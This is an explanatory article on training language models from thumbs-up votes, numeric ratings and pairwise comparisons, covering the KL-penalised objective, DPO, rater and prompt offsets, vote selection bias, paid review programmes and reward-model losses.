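# Learning from binary and scalar human feedback in language model training

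## Background: how a language model is trained on judgments

A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text. Pretraining sets these probabilities by training the model to predict a very large body of writing, and fine-tuning on example answers then trains it to respond to requests. Neither step provides much information about which of the model's possible responses people would find good. Developers therefore collect human judgments of the model's own responses and train it on them, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

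In the best-known form of RLHF, people choose the better of two responses. Outside the laboratory, people mostly judge one response at a time, by pressing a thumb icon under a chatbot's answer or giving it a score. Models can also be trained on these single judgments, but this raises a difficulty that training on pairs avoids. A little algebra shows its source.

### Three ways to judge a response

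Suppose a user asks whether cooked rice can go in the freezer. Response A is "Yes: cool it quickly, seal it in a bag, and reheat it until it steams." Response B is "Yes." One rater might judge the two like this:

| Kind of judgment | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Binary feedback | thumbs-up | thumbs-up |
| Scalar feedback (1 to 7) | 6 | 4 |
| Comparison | better | worse |

Binary feedback is a yes-or-no judgment of one response. Scalar feedback is a number that a person or machine gives to one response. For example, a machine might score a piece of code by the share of tests it passes. A comparison is a judgment that one of two responses to the same prompt is better.

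The thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels do not show the difference between A and B. The comparison shows that difference, but not that both answers are acceptable. A rater choosing between a useless answer and a dangerous one would leave the same kind of record. The ratings show both that the answers differ and that they are acceptable, provided a 6 means the same thing to every rater.

A comparison consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, while a single judgment consists of a prompt $x$, one response $y$ and a number $r$. Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024) set $r = 1$ for a thumbs-up in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*.

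### Expected reward minus a KL penalty

The policy, $\pi_\theta(y|x)$, is the model being trained, which defines a probability distribution over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$. The reward $r(x,y)$ is the number that training is meant to increase. It may be the judgment itself or the output of a reward model, a second network that predicts the judgment a response would receive.

Maximising expected reward alone is a bad training goal. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the best policy under this goal puts all its probability on the single top-scoring response, or spreads it over the top scorers if there are ties. Better exploration or a perfect reward would not prevent this. For example, a model could maximise its reward by answering every request for a poem with the same excellent poem, but it would not be very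 useful.

The standard remedy is to charge the policy for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model from which training started:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big)$ over responses sampled from the policy. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The constant $\beta$ controls how strongly the divergence is penalized.

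Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied this penalty to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, for several reasons. The penalty keeps responses varied and keeps the policy in the region where the reward model has seen data and its predictions are meaningful. It also helped define their style tasks, because raters judged only style while the penalty kept the text coherent and on topic. When they used a sentiment classifier as the reward, policies allowed to drift further scored higher but wrote less natural text.

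In practice they subtracted $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ from the reward of each sampled response and maximised the result with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm that repeatedly samples responses and makes those with higher rewards more likely.

### The best policy, with numbers

The objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

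Each response's probability is its reference probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, then divided by the partition function $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to one.

The proof is short. Taking logarithms of the solution and rearranging gives $r(x,y) = \beta\log\big(\pi^*(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big) + \beta\log Z(x)$. Substitute this for the reward in the objective, and for each prompt the objective becomes

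$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot|x)\big).$$

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second term is largest when the divergence is zero, which happens only at $\pi_\theta = \pi^*$. Korbak and colleagues interpret this result as Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior, the exponentiated reward as the evidence and $\pi^*$ as the posterior. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the same result for the whole sequence of states an agent passes through.

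A prompt might have only three possible responses, with reference probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The first has a reward of 1, the others have a reward of 0, and $\beta = 0.5$.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Probability × exp(reward/β) | Best policy | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 1 | 3.69 | 0.88 | 0.28 |
| Second | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.07 | −0.72 |
| Third | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.05 | −0.72 |
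| Total | 1.00 | | Z = 4.19 | 1.00 | |

The probability of the first response rises from 0.50 to 0.88. The other two become less likely but keep their ratio of three to two, since they have the same reward. The objective is 0.72 at this policy, compared with 0.50 for the unchanged reference model and 0.65 for a policy that always gives the first response. Always giving the first response scores lower than 0.72 because moving the remaining probability there increases the divergence penalty by more than it increases the expected reward. The result depends strongly on $\beta$. At $\beta = 5$ the probability of the first response rises only to 0.55, and at $\beta = 0.1$ it exceeds 0.9999.

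The last column is the implicit reward, $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which measures how much a policy has raised or lowered a response's probability relative to the reference model. For all three responses, it is lower than the reward by $\beta \log Z(x)$, which is 0.72 here. The first response earned a reward of 1 and has an implicit reward of 0.28, while the other two earned 0 and have −0.72.

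### Learning from comparisons

To train on comparisons one needs a link between rewards and choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 in which the chance that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the gap between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73 and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) compare this to chess ratings, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Developers fit a reward model by adjusting it to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The formula implies that mistakes nearly disappear as the gap grows, but people misclick at any gap, so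 Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) removes the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, put the policy's implicit reward where Bradley-Terry has the reward, which gives a loss that depends on nothing but the policy, the reference model and the recorded choices:

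$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\hat r$ is the implicit reward of a response, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all the recorded comparisons. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so both implicit rewards are zero and the predicted chance of the rater's choice is 0.5. Each step pushes the preferred response's probability up and the rejected one's down, and pushes hardest on pairs that the implicit rewards rank in the wrong order. Training does not involve sampling from the model. In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found DPO better than PPO at controlling sentiment and at least as good on summaries and single-turn dialogue. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits DPO with simpler implementation and more stable training.

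### What cancels in a comparison

DPO works because of a cancellation. For one response, the solution of the KL objective says

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

For two responses to the same prompt, subtract one such equation from the other. The term $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the same in both and drops out:

$$r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_2|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2|x)}.$$

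In the worked example, 0.28 minus −0.72 gives back the true gap of 1. Anyone training on comparisons can forget that $Z(x)$ exists.

With a single judgment, there is no second response to subtract, so the extra term does not cancel. If we ignored that term and fit the implicit reward directly to the reward, the first response would need a probability of $0.5 \times e^{2}$, or 3.69, while the other two stayed at 0.3 and 0.2. These targets add up to 4.19, which is $Z$ again. Since a policy's probabilities must add up to 1, the fit cannot match all three rewards exactly.

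$Z(x)$ is also hard to compute, because it is a sum over every text the model could write. Sampling responses from the reference model gives an estimate, but a rare response with a very high reward can dominate the sum, and a modest sample will probably miss it. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) calculated in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* that a usable estimate would take about $10^{40}$ samples when rewards follow a standard normal distribution and $\beta = 0.1$.

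The same algebra applies to anything else that adds a constant to the reward of every response to a prompt. Some prompts get high scores whatever the model writes, and others, such as requests it has to decline, get low ones. If we add 0.5 to all three rewards in the example, $Z$ rises from 4.19 to 11.40, $\beta\log Z$ rises by exactly 0.5, and the best policy stays the same. Rafailov and colleagues prove that reward functions that differ only by a function of the prompt always lead to the same best policy and, under Bradley-Terry, to the same choices between responses. The offset is therefore harmless in principle, but a single recorded score of 1.5 doesn't show how much of it comes from the prompt and how much from the response.

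Offsets also arise between raters, and these do more damage. In the rice example, the first, lenient rater gave A a 6 and B a 4. A stricter rater might give them 3 and 1. Both raters would choose A in a direct comparison. But if the strict rater sees only A and the lenient rater sees only B, A gets a 3 and B gets a 4, so the worse answer has the higher score. If both raters press thumbs-up for anything they would score 4 or higher, A gets a thumbs-down and B a thumbs-up. This offset is not a function of the prompt, so the result about equivalent rewards does not apply. Averaging over many randomly assigned raters would shrink the error, but in a deployed chatbot, usually only one user sees a given response, and that user was not assigned at random.

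The cancellation requires the same person to judge both responses, and it removes only what affects both equally. If a rater likes long answers, that preference still favours the longer response in a comparison, just as it does in a rating.

Comparisons avoid the offsets, but they also discard the level, so they don't determine whether each response's probability should rise or fall. Suppose the only data on the three-response prompt is a comparison between the first and second responses, with the true gap of 1. The best policy fits that gap, but so does a policy that lowers the first response from 0.50 to 0.40, lowers the second to 0.03, and raises the third, which nobody judged, from 0.20 to 0.57. Matrenok and colleagues cite evidence that this is a practical problem: methods that learn from differences often reduce the probability of both responses in a pair, and the probability drifts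 towards text outside the data. Judging each response on its own, with $Z(x)$ handled properly, would give each one a definite target. This is the reason to accept the offsets, although most of the later difficulties of training on votes and scores come from trying to handle them.

### From key presses to comparisons and back

The first methods used single judgments. In *TAMER* (2008), W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin proposed training a program on a person's approval and disapproval instead of a programmed reward. In their follow-up, *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009), people pressed one key for positive feedback and another for negative. The program learned to predict the feedback for each action and chose the action with the highest prediction. Nine people trained it to play Tetris, and by the third game it cleared about 66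 lines on average, while the best of the other learning methods in the paper's table cleared 5. Some of those methods cleared hundreds of thousands of lines after thousands of games, so the advantage of human feedback was faster learning at the start.

Two details of that system are relevant to the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a chatbot's replies. The program did not learn from moments when the trainer pressed no key, because the trainer might just have stopped paying attention. Knox and Stone also suspected that trainers raise their standards as the program improves, which would make the same key press mean different things early and late in training. They called the feedback a "moving target", but said they had not tested the idea.

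In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used comparisons instead of scores. Their raters watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, of simulated robots or Atari games and chose the better one. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 such choices, made in less than an hour. They said they chose comparisons mainly because, in their experience, people found it much easier to be consistent when comparing than when scoring. Their controlled experiment used the simulator's true rewards in place of human scores, so it did not measure how consistent people are. In that experiment, comparisons worked much better than scores on the robot tasks, probably because the scale of the rewards varied so much. Neither was consistently better on Atari, where the rewards had been clipped to little more than their sign.

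Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language models in 2019 and reported the same problem with absolute numbers in a footnote about early experiments. Comparisons were noisy too. The task was to choose the best of four texts, so two people choosing at random would agree 25% of the time. The researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time, and with their hired labellers 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on summaries.

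Yes-or-no labels were still used, in another role. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) describes a Google dialogue model of the same name that learned from crowdworkers' labels. The crowdworkers answered "yes", "no" or "maybe" when asked whether each response was sensible, specific and interesting. Five people labelled each response, and a quality counted as present if at least three said yes. For safety, two of three people had to find no violation of each safety objective.

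The team trained LaMDA to predict these labels. At each turn the system generated several candidate responses, dropped those with a predicted safety below a threshold, and ranked the rest by a weighted sum of the three quality predictions, with sensibleness given triple weight. The team also used the predictions to filter 2.5 million turns of dialogue down to 800,000 good ones for further fine-tuning. The labels were thus used to select text, without reinforcement learning. The team asked for three qualities because empty replies can score well on sensibleness alone. A program that replies "I don't know" to questions and "Ok" to anything else gets 70% for sensibleness, higher than some large dialogue models of the time.

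RLHF with comparisons still became the standard method. DPO reduced the compute needed to train on comparisons, but raters still had to supply them. Judgments of single responses returned as training data in 2024. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a loss that needs only a label of desirable or undesirable for each response. Richemond and colleagues fitted the policy to numeric rewards by regression and learned the $\beta\log Z(x)$ term with a second network.

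They argued mostly that thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes are far more plentiful than comparisons, because users give them while using a product, whereas comparisons come from paid raters. Richemond and colleagues add that comparing gets harder as models improve, since raters must then choose between two strong responses. This second point is weaker, because when two answers are too close for a rater to separate, both will usually get the same vote, which gives no more information about which is better than a failed comparison would.

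## Collecting votes and ratings

Votes are plentiful, but they cover only the responses that someone chose to vote on. If people are more likely to vote when a response annoys them, the votes make the model look worse than it is, and collecting more votes of the same kind does not correct this bias.

### Who bothers to vote

Suppose a chatbot writes 1,000 responses, 800 good and 200 bad. The only votes are a thumbs-up on 1% of the good responses and a thumbs-down on 4% of the bad ones, which is 8 of each. Half the votes are positive, although 80% of the responses were good.

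Write $g$ for the share of responses that are good, $a$ for the chance that a good response gets a thumbs-up, and $b$ for the chance that a bad one gets a thumbs-down. Then

$$\frac{\text{thumbs-up votes}}{\text{thumbs-down votes}} = \frac{g}{1-g}\times\frac{a}{b}.$$

In the example, the true odds are 4 to 1 and $a/b$ is 1/4, so half the votes are positive. That share would be the same with a million responses. A much worse model, with only half its responses good, would also get 50% positive votes if its users voted on good and bad responses equally often, so the two models can't be distinguished from votes alone.

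Comparing two versions of a model works better. If the next version writes 900 good responses out of 1,000 and voting habits stay the same, it gets 9 upvotes and 4 downvotes. Approval rises from 50% to 69%, while the share of good responses rises only from 80% to 90%. But the ratio of upvotes to downvotes rises by a factor of 2.25, and so does the ratio of good responses to bad ones, from 4 to 9.

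This only works while $a/b$ stays fixed, and a redesign of the app can change that ratio. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) inspected 40 AI products and features, 32 of which collected feedback. Almost all of the 32 asked for negative feedback, but they asked for positive feedback much less often or in less detail. Some collected both kinds on the web but only negative feedback on phones. The measured approval of such a product would fall whenever its users moved to phones, even if the model had not changed.

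A developer can estimate the two voting rates by paying someone to judge a random sample of all responses, including those without votes. If 80% of the sample is good, the 8 thumbs-up came from about 800 good responses and the 8 thumbs-down from about 200 bad ones. Each thumbs-up then represents about 100 responses and each thumbs-down about 25, so weighting the votes by these numbers restores the true proportions.

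The weights correct the totals, but using them requires assuming that bad responses with votes resemble bad responses without them, which is doubtful. A user notices at once when a chatbot refuses a harmless request, but may never find out that a history answer gave a wrong date. The thumbs-down votes would then include too many refusals and too few factual errors, and reweighting good responses against bad ones would not change that.

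A missing vote gives very little information about whether a response is good. Of the 984 responses without a vote, 792 are good (80.5%, compared with 80% overall). Counting missing votes as mild approval would label the other 192 responses as good when they are bad. Developers still need to log responses without votes to calculate voting rates.

### What a thumbs-up measures

A simple model of strict and lenient raters makes the chance of a thumbs-up depend on the quality of the response minus how demanding the person is:

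$$P(\text{thumbs-up} \mid x, y, j) = \sigma\big(q(x,y) - t_j\big)$$

Here $q(x,y)$ is the quality of the response, $t_j$ is person $j$'s threshold, and $\sigma$ is the same function as in the Bradley-Terry model. Examiners call this formula the Rasch model and use a pupil's ability in place of quality and a question's difficulty in place of the threshold.

A lenient person with a threshold of 0 gives a response of quality 1 a thumbs-up 73% of the time, and a demanding person with a threshold of 2 does so 27% of the time. The demanding person gives a better response, of quality 2, a thumbs-up only 50% of the time. The worse response can therefore get a higher share of thumbs-up if the lenient person rates it, as in the rice example.

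The share of thumbs-up therefore measures how many people's thresholds a response clears, but gives little information about how far above them the response is. For people with a threshold of 0, a response of quality 4 gets approval 98.2% of the time and one of quality 6 gets it 99.8% of the time, so it takes several hundred votes on each to tell them apart. As a model improves, an easy question such as "Was this helpful?" stops being informative, and the developer needs one with a higher threshold, such as "Would you send this email without changing it?"

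Changing the question can also change what the answer is about:

| Question | Who can answer it | What a yes measures |
|---|---|---|
| Was this helpful? | The user, at once | Satisfaction on reading the response |
| Would you use this as it is? | The user, at once | Whether it needs more work, as far as the user can tell |
| Did this solve your problem? | The user, later | The outcome, including the user's own effort |
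| Is every claim correct? | Someone able to check | Accuracy |
| Does this follow the guidelines? | A trained reviewer | Agreement with the developer's policy |

A yes to the first question need not mean that the response did the user any good.

Developers can separate a response's quality from a rater's strictness only if several people judge the same responses. They can arrange this with paid raters, but rarely with chatbot users. They can then correct for each paid rater's strictness when normalising the rewards.

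There is one useful exception. Suppose the same person votes on two responses to the same prompt, and one gets a thumbs-up and the other a thumbs-down. If the votes are independent, the odds that the first response is the one with the thumbs-up are

$$\frac{e^{q_1 - t_j}}{e^{q_2 - t_j}} = e^{q_1 - q_2}.$$

The threshold cancels, and the probability is $\sigma(q_1 - q_2)$, which is the Bradley-Terry formula. So a user who dislikes an answer, asks for another and likes the second one has supplied a comparison without meaning to. These pairs can be recovered if each vote is stored with its user and prompt.

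### Judging by behaviour

People also show what they think of a response by what they do with it. A programmer accepts a suggested line of code or keeps typing, and a chatbot user copies an answer or asks for a new one. These signals take no extra effort from users, and every suggestion they see gets some reaction, so the feedback includes people who would not choose to vote.

But accepting a suggestion shows only that taking it seemed quicker than typing at that moment. A programmer might accept a function with a mistake because it is easy to fix, or accept a line and delete it after a test fails. Checking whether the code is still there the next day measures usefulness better, but the result comes later and also depends on other changes to the file. Copying is just as ambiguous, since someone may copy an answer to use it or to show a colleague that it is wrong. Emoji reactions, such as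 the Love reactions that Meta collected, fall between votes and behaviour, because people send them partly out of politeness.

eBay's machine translations of product titles show how badly explicit ratings from users can turn out. *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (2018) describes about 148,000 star ratings that users gave to 69,412 translated titles. Three bilingual experts then rated 1,000 of the translations again. The correlation between the experts' average ratings and the users' was −0.05, so the users' stars contained essentially no information about quality as the experts saw it. Even the experts found it hard to rate these titles reliably. Training on the stars failed, and the researchers turned to signals from how people used eBay's search instead. One possible explanation is that shoppers were rating the product.

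### Paying reviewers

A developer who pays reviewers can choose which responses they judge and tell them what to look for. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, an investigation for the news site 404 Media, that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate and critique the chatbot's replies. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models.

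The French technology site Clubic puts the number of contractors at about a hundred and describes the procedure in more detail. The reviewer reads a user's prompt, sometimes along with a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about that user, and writes one sentence on what the user wanted. The reviewer then compares four responses and notes at least three points on which they match or miss the behaviour OpenAI wants. Finally, the reviewer scores each response from 1 (unacceptable) to 7 (hard to improve) and justifies the scores in writing.

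Having one person score four responses to the same prompt avoids much of the trouble with single ratings, because the rater and prompt offsets cancel in the differences between the scores. The scores also still show absolute quality, since four bad responses can get 1, 1, 2 and 2. But the four scores probably influence one another. A mediocre response may get a 6 because the other three are poor.

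According to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, these reviewers flag obvious factual mistakes but do not otherwise grade accuracy. They check whether a response answers the question and look for sycophancy, a patronising tone, too many emojis and claims to personal experience. A polished response with a subtle error could therefore get a 7. Training on these scores alone would reward relevance and an appropriate tone, so a developer would need another source of reward for accuracy.

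The meaning of a score can also change over time. One reviewer complained that the guidelines keep changing and often contradict themselves. The standard "hard to improve" also shifts, because it depends on the best answer a reviewer can imagine, and reviewers who read better answers every month will imagine better ones. Knox and Stone suspected this drift in their trainers. Storing the date and guideline version with every score at least makes it possible to check for drift.

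Reviewers also have to guess what each user wanted, because they are reading other people's conversations. If they write the guess down in a sentence, someone else can check it. The pool of conversations is not a random sample of ChatGPT use. Workplace conversations are probably scarce, because the setting that lets OpenAI use chats to improve its models is on by default for Free, Plus and Pro accounts and off by default for Enterprise, Business and Edu accounts.

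The method raises privacy concerns and costs money. OpenAI runs the chats through a filter that removes personal details, but International Business Times Australia's *Inside Project Lily* quotes the company's admission that the filter can miss "uncommon identifying information", especially in short conversations. A person who works with the prompts told Cox that users would not imagine a contractor analysing them. One reviewer earned over $50 an hour. At that rate, if scoring a set of four responses took ten minutes, each score would cost about $2 in wages, whereas a user's vote is free.

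### Are comparisons more reliable than ratings?

Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because people seemed to find them easier to make consistently. Direct tests only partly support this belief.

For *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) took 400 German sentences from TED talks and two English translations of each. They chose pairs that differed clearly in quality but little in length. Sixteen university students rated the 800 translations from 1 to 5, and fourteen others chose the better translation in each pair or stated no preference. Each group repeated its task on 100 of the pairs, which showed how consistent each student's judgments were.

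The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

| Agreement (alpha) | Ratings from 1 to 5 | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Between raters | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Between raters, after adjusting for each rater's average and spread | 0.28 | |
| Within one rater, on repeated items | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Between raters, after removing inconsistent raters | 0.51 (8 raters left) | 0.39 (5 raters left) |
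| Between raters, after removing contested items | 0.32 | 0.35 |

Agreement between two raters was about equally poor whether they were rating or comparing. Individual raters were somewhat more consistent with themselves when comparing, but with so few raters the difference was not statistically significant. They also found comparing slightly easier, giving it 5.7 against 4.8 for rating on a scale where 10 is very easy. They struggled to weigh different kinds of error against each other when rating, and to judge pairs that were similar or similarly bad when comparing.

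*Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) overstates the evidence that ratings are more reliable when it cites the figures of 0.51 and 0.39 from this study. They come from the 8 and 5 most consistent raters, chosen with a different cutoff for each format. Before that selection, there was almost no difference in reliability between the formats.

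Kreutzer and colleagues got better results from training on ratings than on comparisons. They fitted one reward model to the adjusted and averaged ratings and another to the comparisons, then used each to improve a translation system. BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, rose from 27.0 to 28.1 with the ratings and to 27.8 with the comparisons. The advantage may depend on having several people rate each translation, since averaging removes much of the noise, whereas a chatbot response has only one user's vote. The researchers suspected that both reward models overfitted the small set of judgments.

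In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) found that ratings and pairwise comparisons of language model responses often disagree, which they call an inconsistency problem. People rated responses from Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model, from 1 to 7. Separately, people compared pairs of the same responses and could call them equal. The researchers converted the ratings into comparisons by checking which response scored higher. The two formats agreed on only 40.6% of 500 pairs.

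This sounds worse than it is, because a tie in one format and a preference in the other counts as a disagreement:

| Verdicts on a pair | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Both formats prefer the same response | 27.3% |
| Both formats call it a tie | 13.3% |
| One format calls it a tie, the other does not | 45.0% |
| The formats prefer opposite responses | 14.2% |

When ratings and comparisons both produced a preference, they disagreed on 34% of pairs. People also disagree with one another within a single format. Bansal and colleagues compared one person's choices with the pooled verdict of three others, gave half credit when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. Under the same scoring rule, agreement between ratings and comparisons is 63%. The two calculations are not exactly alike, but they suggest that most of the inconsistency comes from ordinary disagreement between people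 and that changing the format adds little.

Their second result is more useful for running a project. They trained separate reward models on ratings and comparisons from GPT-3.5-Turbo, then used each to choose the best of 64 Alpaca responses. When people compared the chosen responses with a reference model's answers, the ratings-based choice raised Alpaca's win rate by 5.3 percentage points and the comparison-based choice raised it by 11.2. When people rated the responses instead, the gains were 5.0 and 4.3 points. That difference is too small to show which was better on 553 prompts, but the large advantage of comparisons disappeared. A team that collects and evaluates feedback in the same format risks measuring how well it does in that format, so it should evaluate in both.

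In *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2023) assume that a rater distorts the true reward in a way that keeps the order of responses right on average. For example, on a scale from 0 to 1, the rater might report $r^2$ plus noise instead of $r$. True rewards of 0.1 and 0.2 then become 0.01 and 0.04, a difference that noise can easily hide. In the worst case, the loss from choosing the wrong responses shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/4}$, where $n$ is the number of ratings, so halving the loss takes 16 times as many ratings. With undistorted comparisons, the loss shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/2}$, so halving it takes four times as many comparisons.

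Comparisons do better here because the researchers assumed that they were free of distortion. When Ji and colleagues gave the comparisons the same distortion as the ratings, this advantage disappeared. Finding the better of two responses then took less than $0.25\sigma^2$ times as many ratings as comparisons, where $\sigma^2$ measures the variance of the noise in the ratings. Fewer ratings than comparisons are therefore needed whenever that variance is 4 or less, which allows for noise with a standard deviation twice the length of the rating scale.

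This second result also depends on its assumptions. With rewards between 0 and 1, a rater under the Bradley-Terry formula chooses the better response at most 73% of the time, however obvious the difference, so the comparisons in this theorem are very noisy. The theory also applies the same distortion to every rater, so it leaves out differences in strictness between raters, which are a disadvantage of ratings. The mathematics therefore shows that the choice between comparisons and ratings depends on how biased and noisy people are in each format, but only experiments can measure that bias and noise.

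Having one person score several responses to the same prompt is a sensible compromise for a team with paid raters, because a single reading provides both each response's score and the differences between responses. When votes come from users, comparisons are rarely available, and the design of the feedback form matters more.

### Designing the form

The most detailed evidence on feedback forms for users comes from Frik and colleagues. Twenty-four eBay employees assessed existing feedback tools, and 13 eBay users then tried a prototype in hour-long interviews. Each user imagined a problem with an AI feature, such as a biased or inaccurate response, and showed how they would report it. eBay funded the work, employs two of the four researchers and edited the manuscript to protect confidential information. The interviews measured what people noticed, understood and preferred, but did not test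 whether a better form makes votes more accurate.

**Scale length.** The eBay users mostly preferred thumbs to five stars. They found it unclear what the stars applied to, and one complained of "too many shades of gray". Paid raters have time for a longer scale. Kreutzer and colleagues used five points and Bansal and colleagues used seven, but neither group tested different lengths. Extra points help only if people use them. In Bansal and colleagues' data, about 80% of responses scored above 4 out of 7, and 41% of pairs tied.

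Written anchors, which describe what each score means, can help spread the scores out. They work best when they refer to something a rater can check, because with labels like "good" and "very good" each rater has to invent a threshold. For the question about freezing rice, a 7 could mean that the answer is hard to improve, a 6 that it is safe to follow but lacks a detail, a 4 that it is correct but the user would have to ask again, and a 1 that following it could make someone ill.

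Kreutzer and colleagues used a fifth of their ratings for translations that the raters had already seen, and spread these repeats across session-sized batches. Repeats show which raters contradict themselves. This is a fairer test than agreement with the majority, because someone with an unusual but consistent opinion passes it. Removing contested items raises agreement but discards the cases on which people really differ. A project also needs several raters to judge some of the same items, so that it can estimate each rater's threshold.

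Frik and colleagues recommend letting users explain a vote through six to eight preset reasons, an "Other" option and a text box, all optional, because users who think they have to explain themselves may leave without submitting their vote. Reasons matter for training because a thumbs-down for a false claim should make the response less likely, while one for a page that failed to load should not. However, the form's wording affects how often users select each reason. The employees found it hard to tell "irrelevant" from "inaccurate", and most users did not realise, or were not sure, that they could select several reasons.

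Every user noticed the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons when they were below the response, but some missed them when they were on top of an image. Users also disagreed about whether they were voting on the text or on the feature as a whole. A label such as "Share feedback on image" should help, since a vote on the whole feature would be wrongly recorded as a rating of the response. Only people who scroll to the end will see buttons placed below a long page.

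Some users who imagined a serious problem, such as harmful content, first looked for a way to report it instead of using the thumbs buttons. Votes will therefore undercount the worst failures unless the developer adds those reports to the same dataset.

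## Training a reward model on votes and ratings

People judge only a small share of a model's responses, and the policy generates new, unjudged ones during training. A reward model predicts the judgment each response would receive. Developers usually start from a language model and replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that turns the network's internal representation of the text into a single number, $s(x,y)$. The meaning of this number depends on the loss they use to train the model.

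### Three losses

For votes, set $v = 1$ for a thumbs-up and $v = 0$ for a thumbs-down. The model's predicted chance of a thumbs-up is $p = \sigma(s(x,y))$, and the usual loss is binary cross-entropy:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\big[\,v\log p + (1-v)\log(1-p)\,\big]$$

If the model predicts a probability $p$ of 80% for a thumbs-up, the loss is 0.22 if the vote is a thumbs-up and 1.61 if it is a thumbs-down. The average loss is lowest when the prediction equals the actual share of thumbs-up. The raw output $s$ is the log-odds, $\log\big(p/(1-p)\big)$, so 0 means 50% and 2.2 means 90%. Since voters have different thresholds, $p$ estimates the share of voters that a response satisfies.

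For a rating $k$, the simplest choice is regression with squared error:

$$\mathcal{L} = \big(s(x,y) - k\big)^2$$

Squared error is lowest when the model's score $s$ equals the average rating. A response that half the raters score 7 and half score 1 therefore gets a 4, as does one that everybody scores 4. Squared error also treats every step on the scale as equal, although raters may find a 7 much harder to give than a 6.

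An ordinal model learns the lengths of the steps. It places cut-points $c_1 < c_2 < \dots < c_{K-1}$ along the range of $s$ and sets

$$P(\text{rating} \le k \mid x,y) = \sigma\big(c_k - s(x,y)\big).$$

The probability of a particular rating is the difference between two neighbouring values of this formula, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual rating. For example, a scale from 1 to 4 might have cut-points at −2, 0 and 3:

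| $s$ | Rating 1 | Rating 2 | Rating 3 | Rating 4 | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 50% | 38% | 11% | 1% | 1.63 |
| 1 | 5% | 22% | 61% | 12% | 2.80 |
| 4 | 0.2% | 2% | 25% | 73% | 3.71 |

Each row is 3 higher in $s$ than the one above it, but the average rating rises first by 1.18 and then by 0.91, so regression would estimate the second improvement as smaller. Only differences in $s$ are meaningful, because adding a constant to $s$ and to all the cut-points leaves every probability unchanged. With a single cut-point, the ordinal model becomes the vote classifier. A developer who knows who gave each rating can shift the cut-points separately for each rater to account for strictness.

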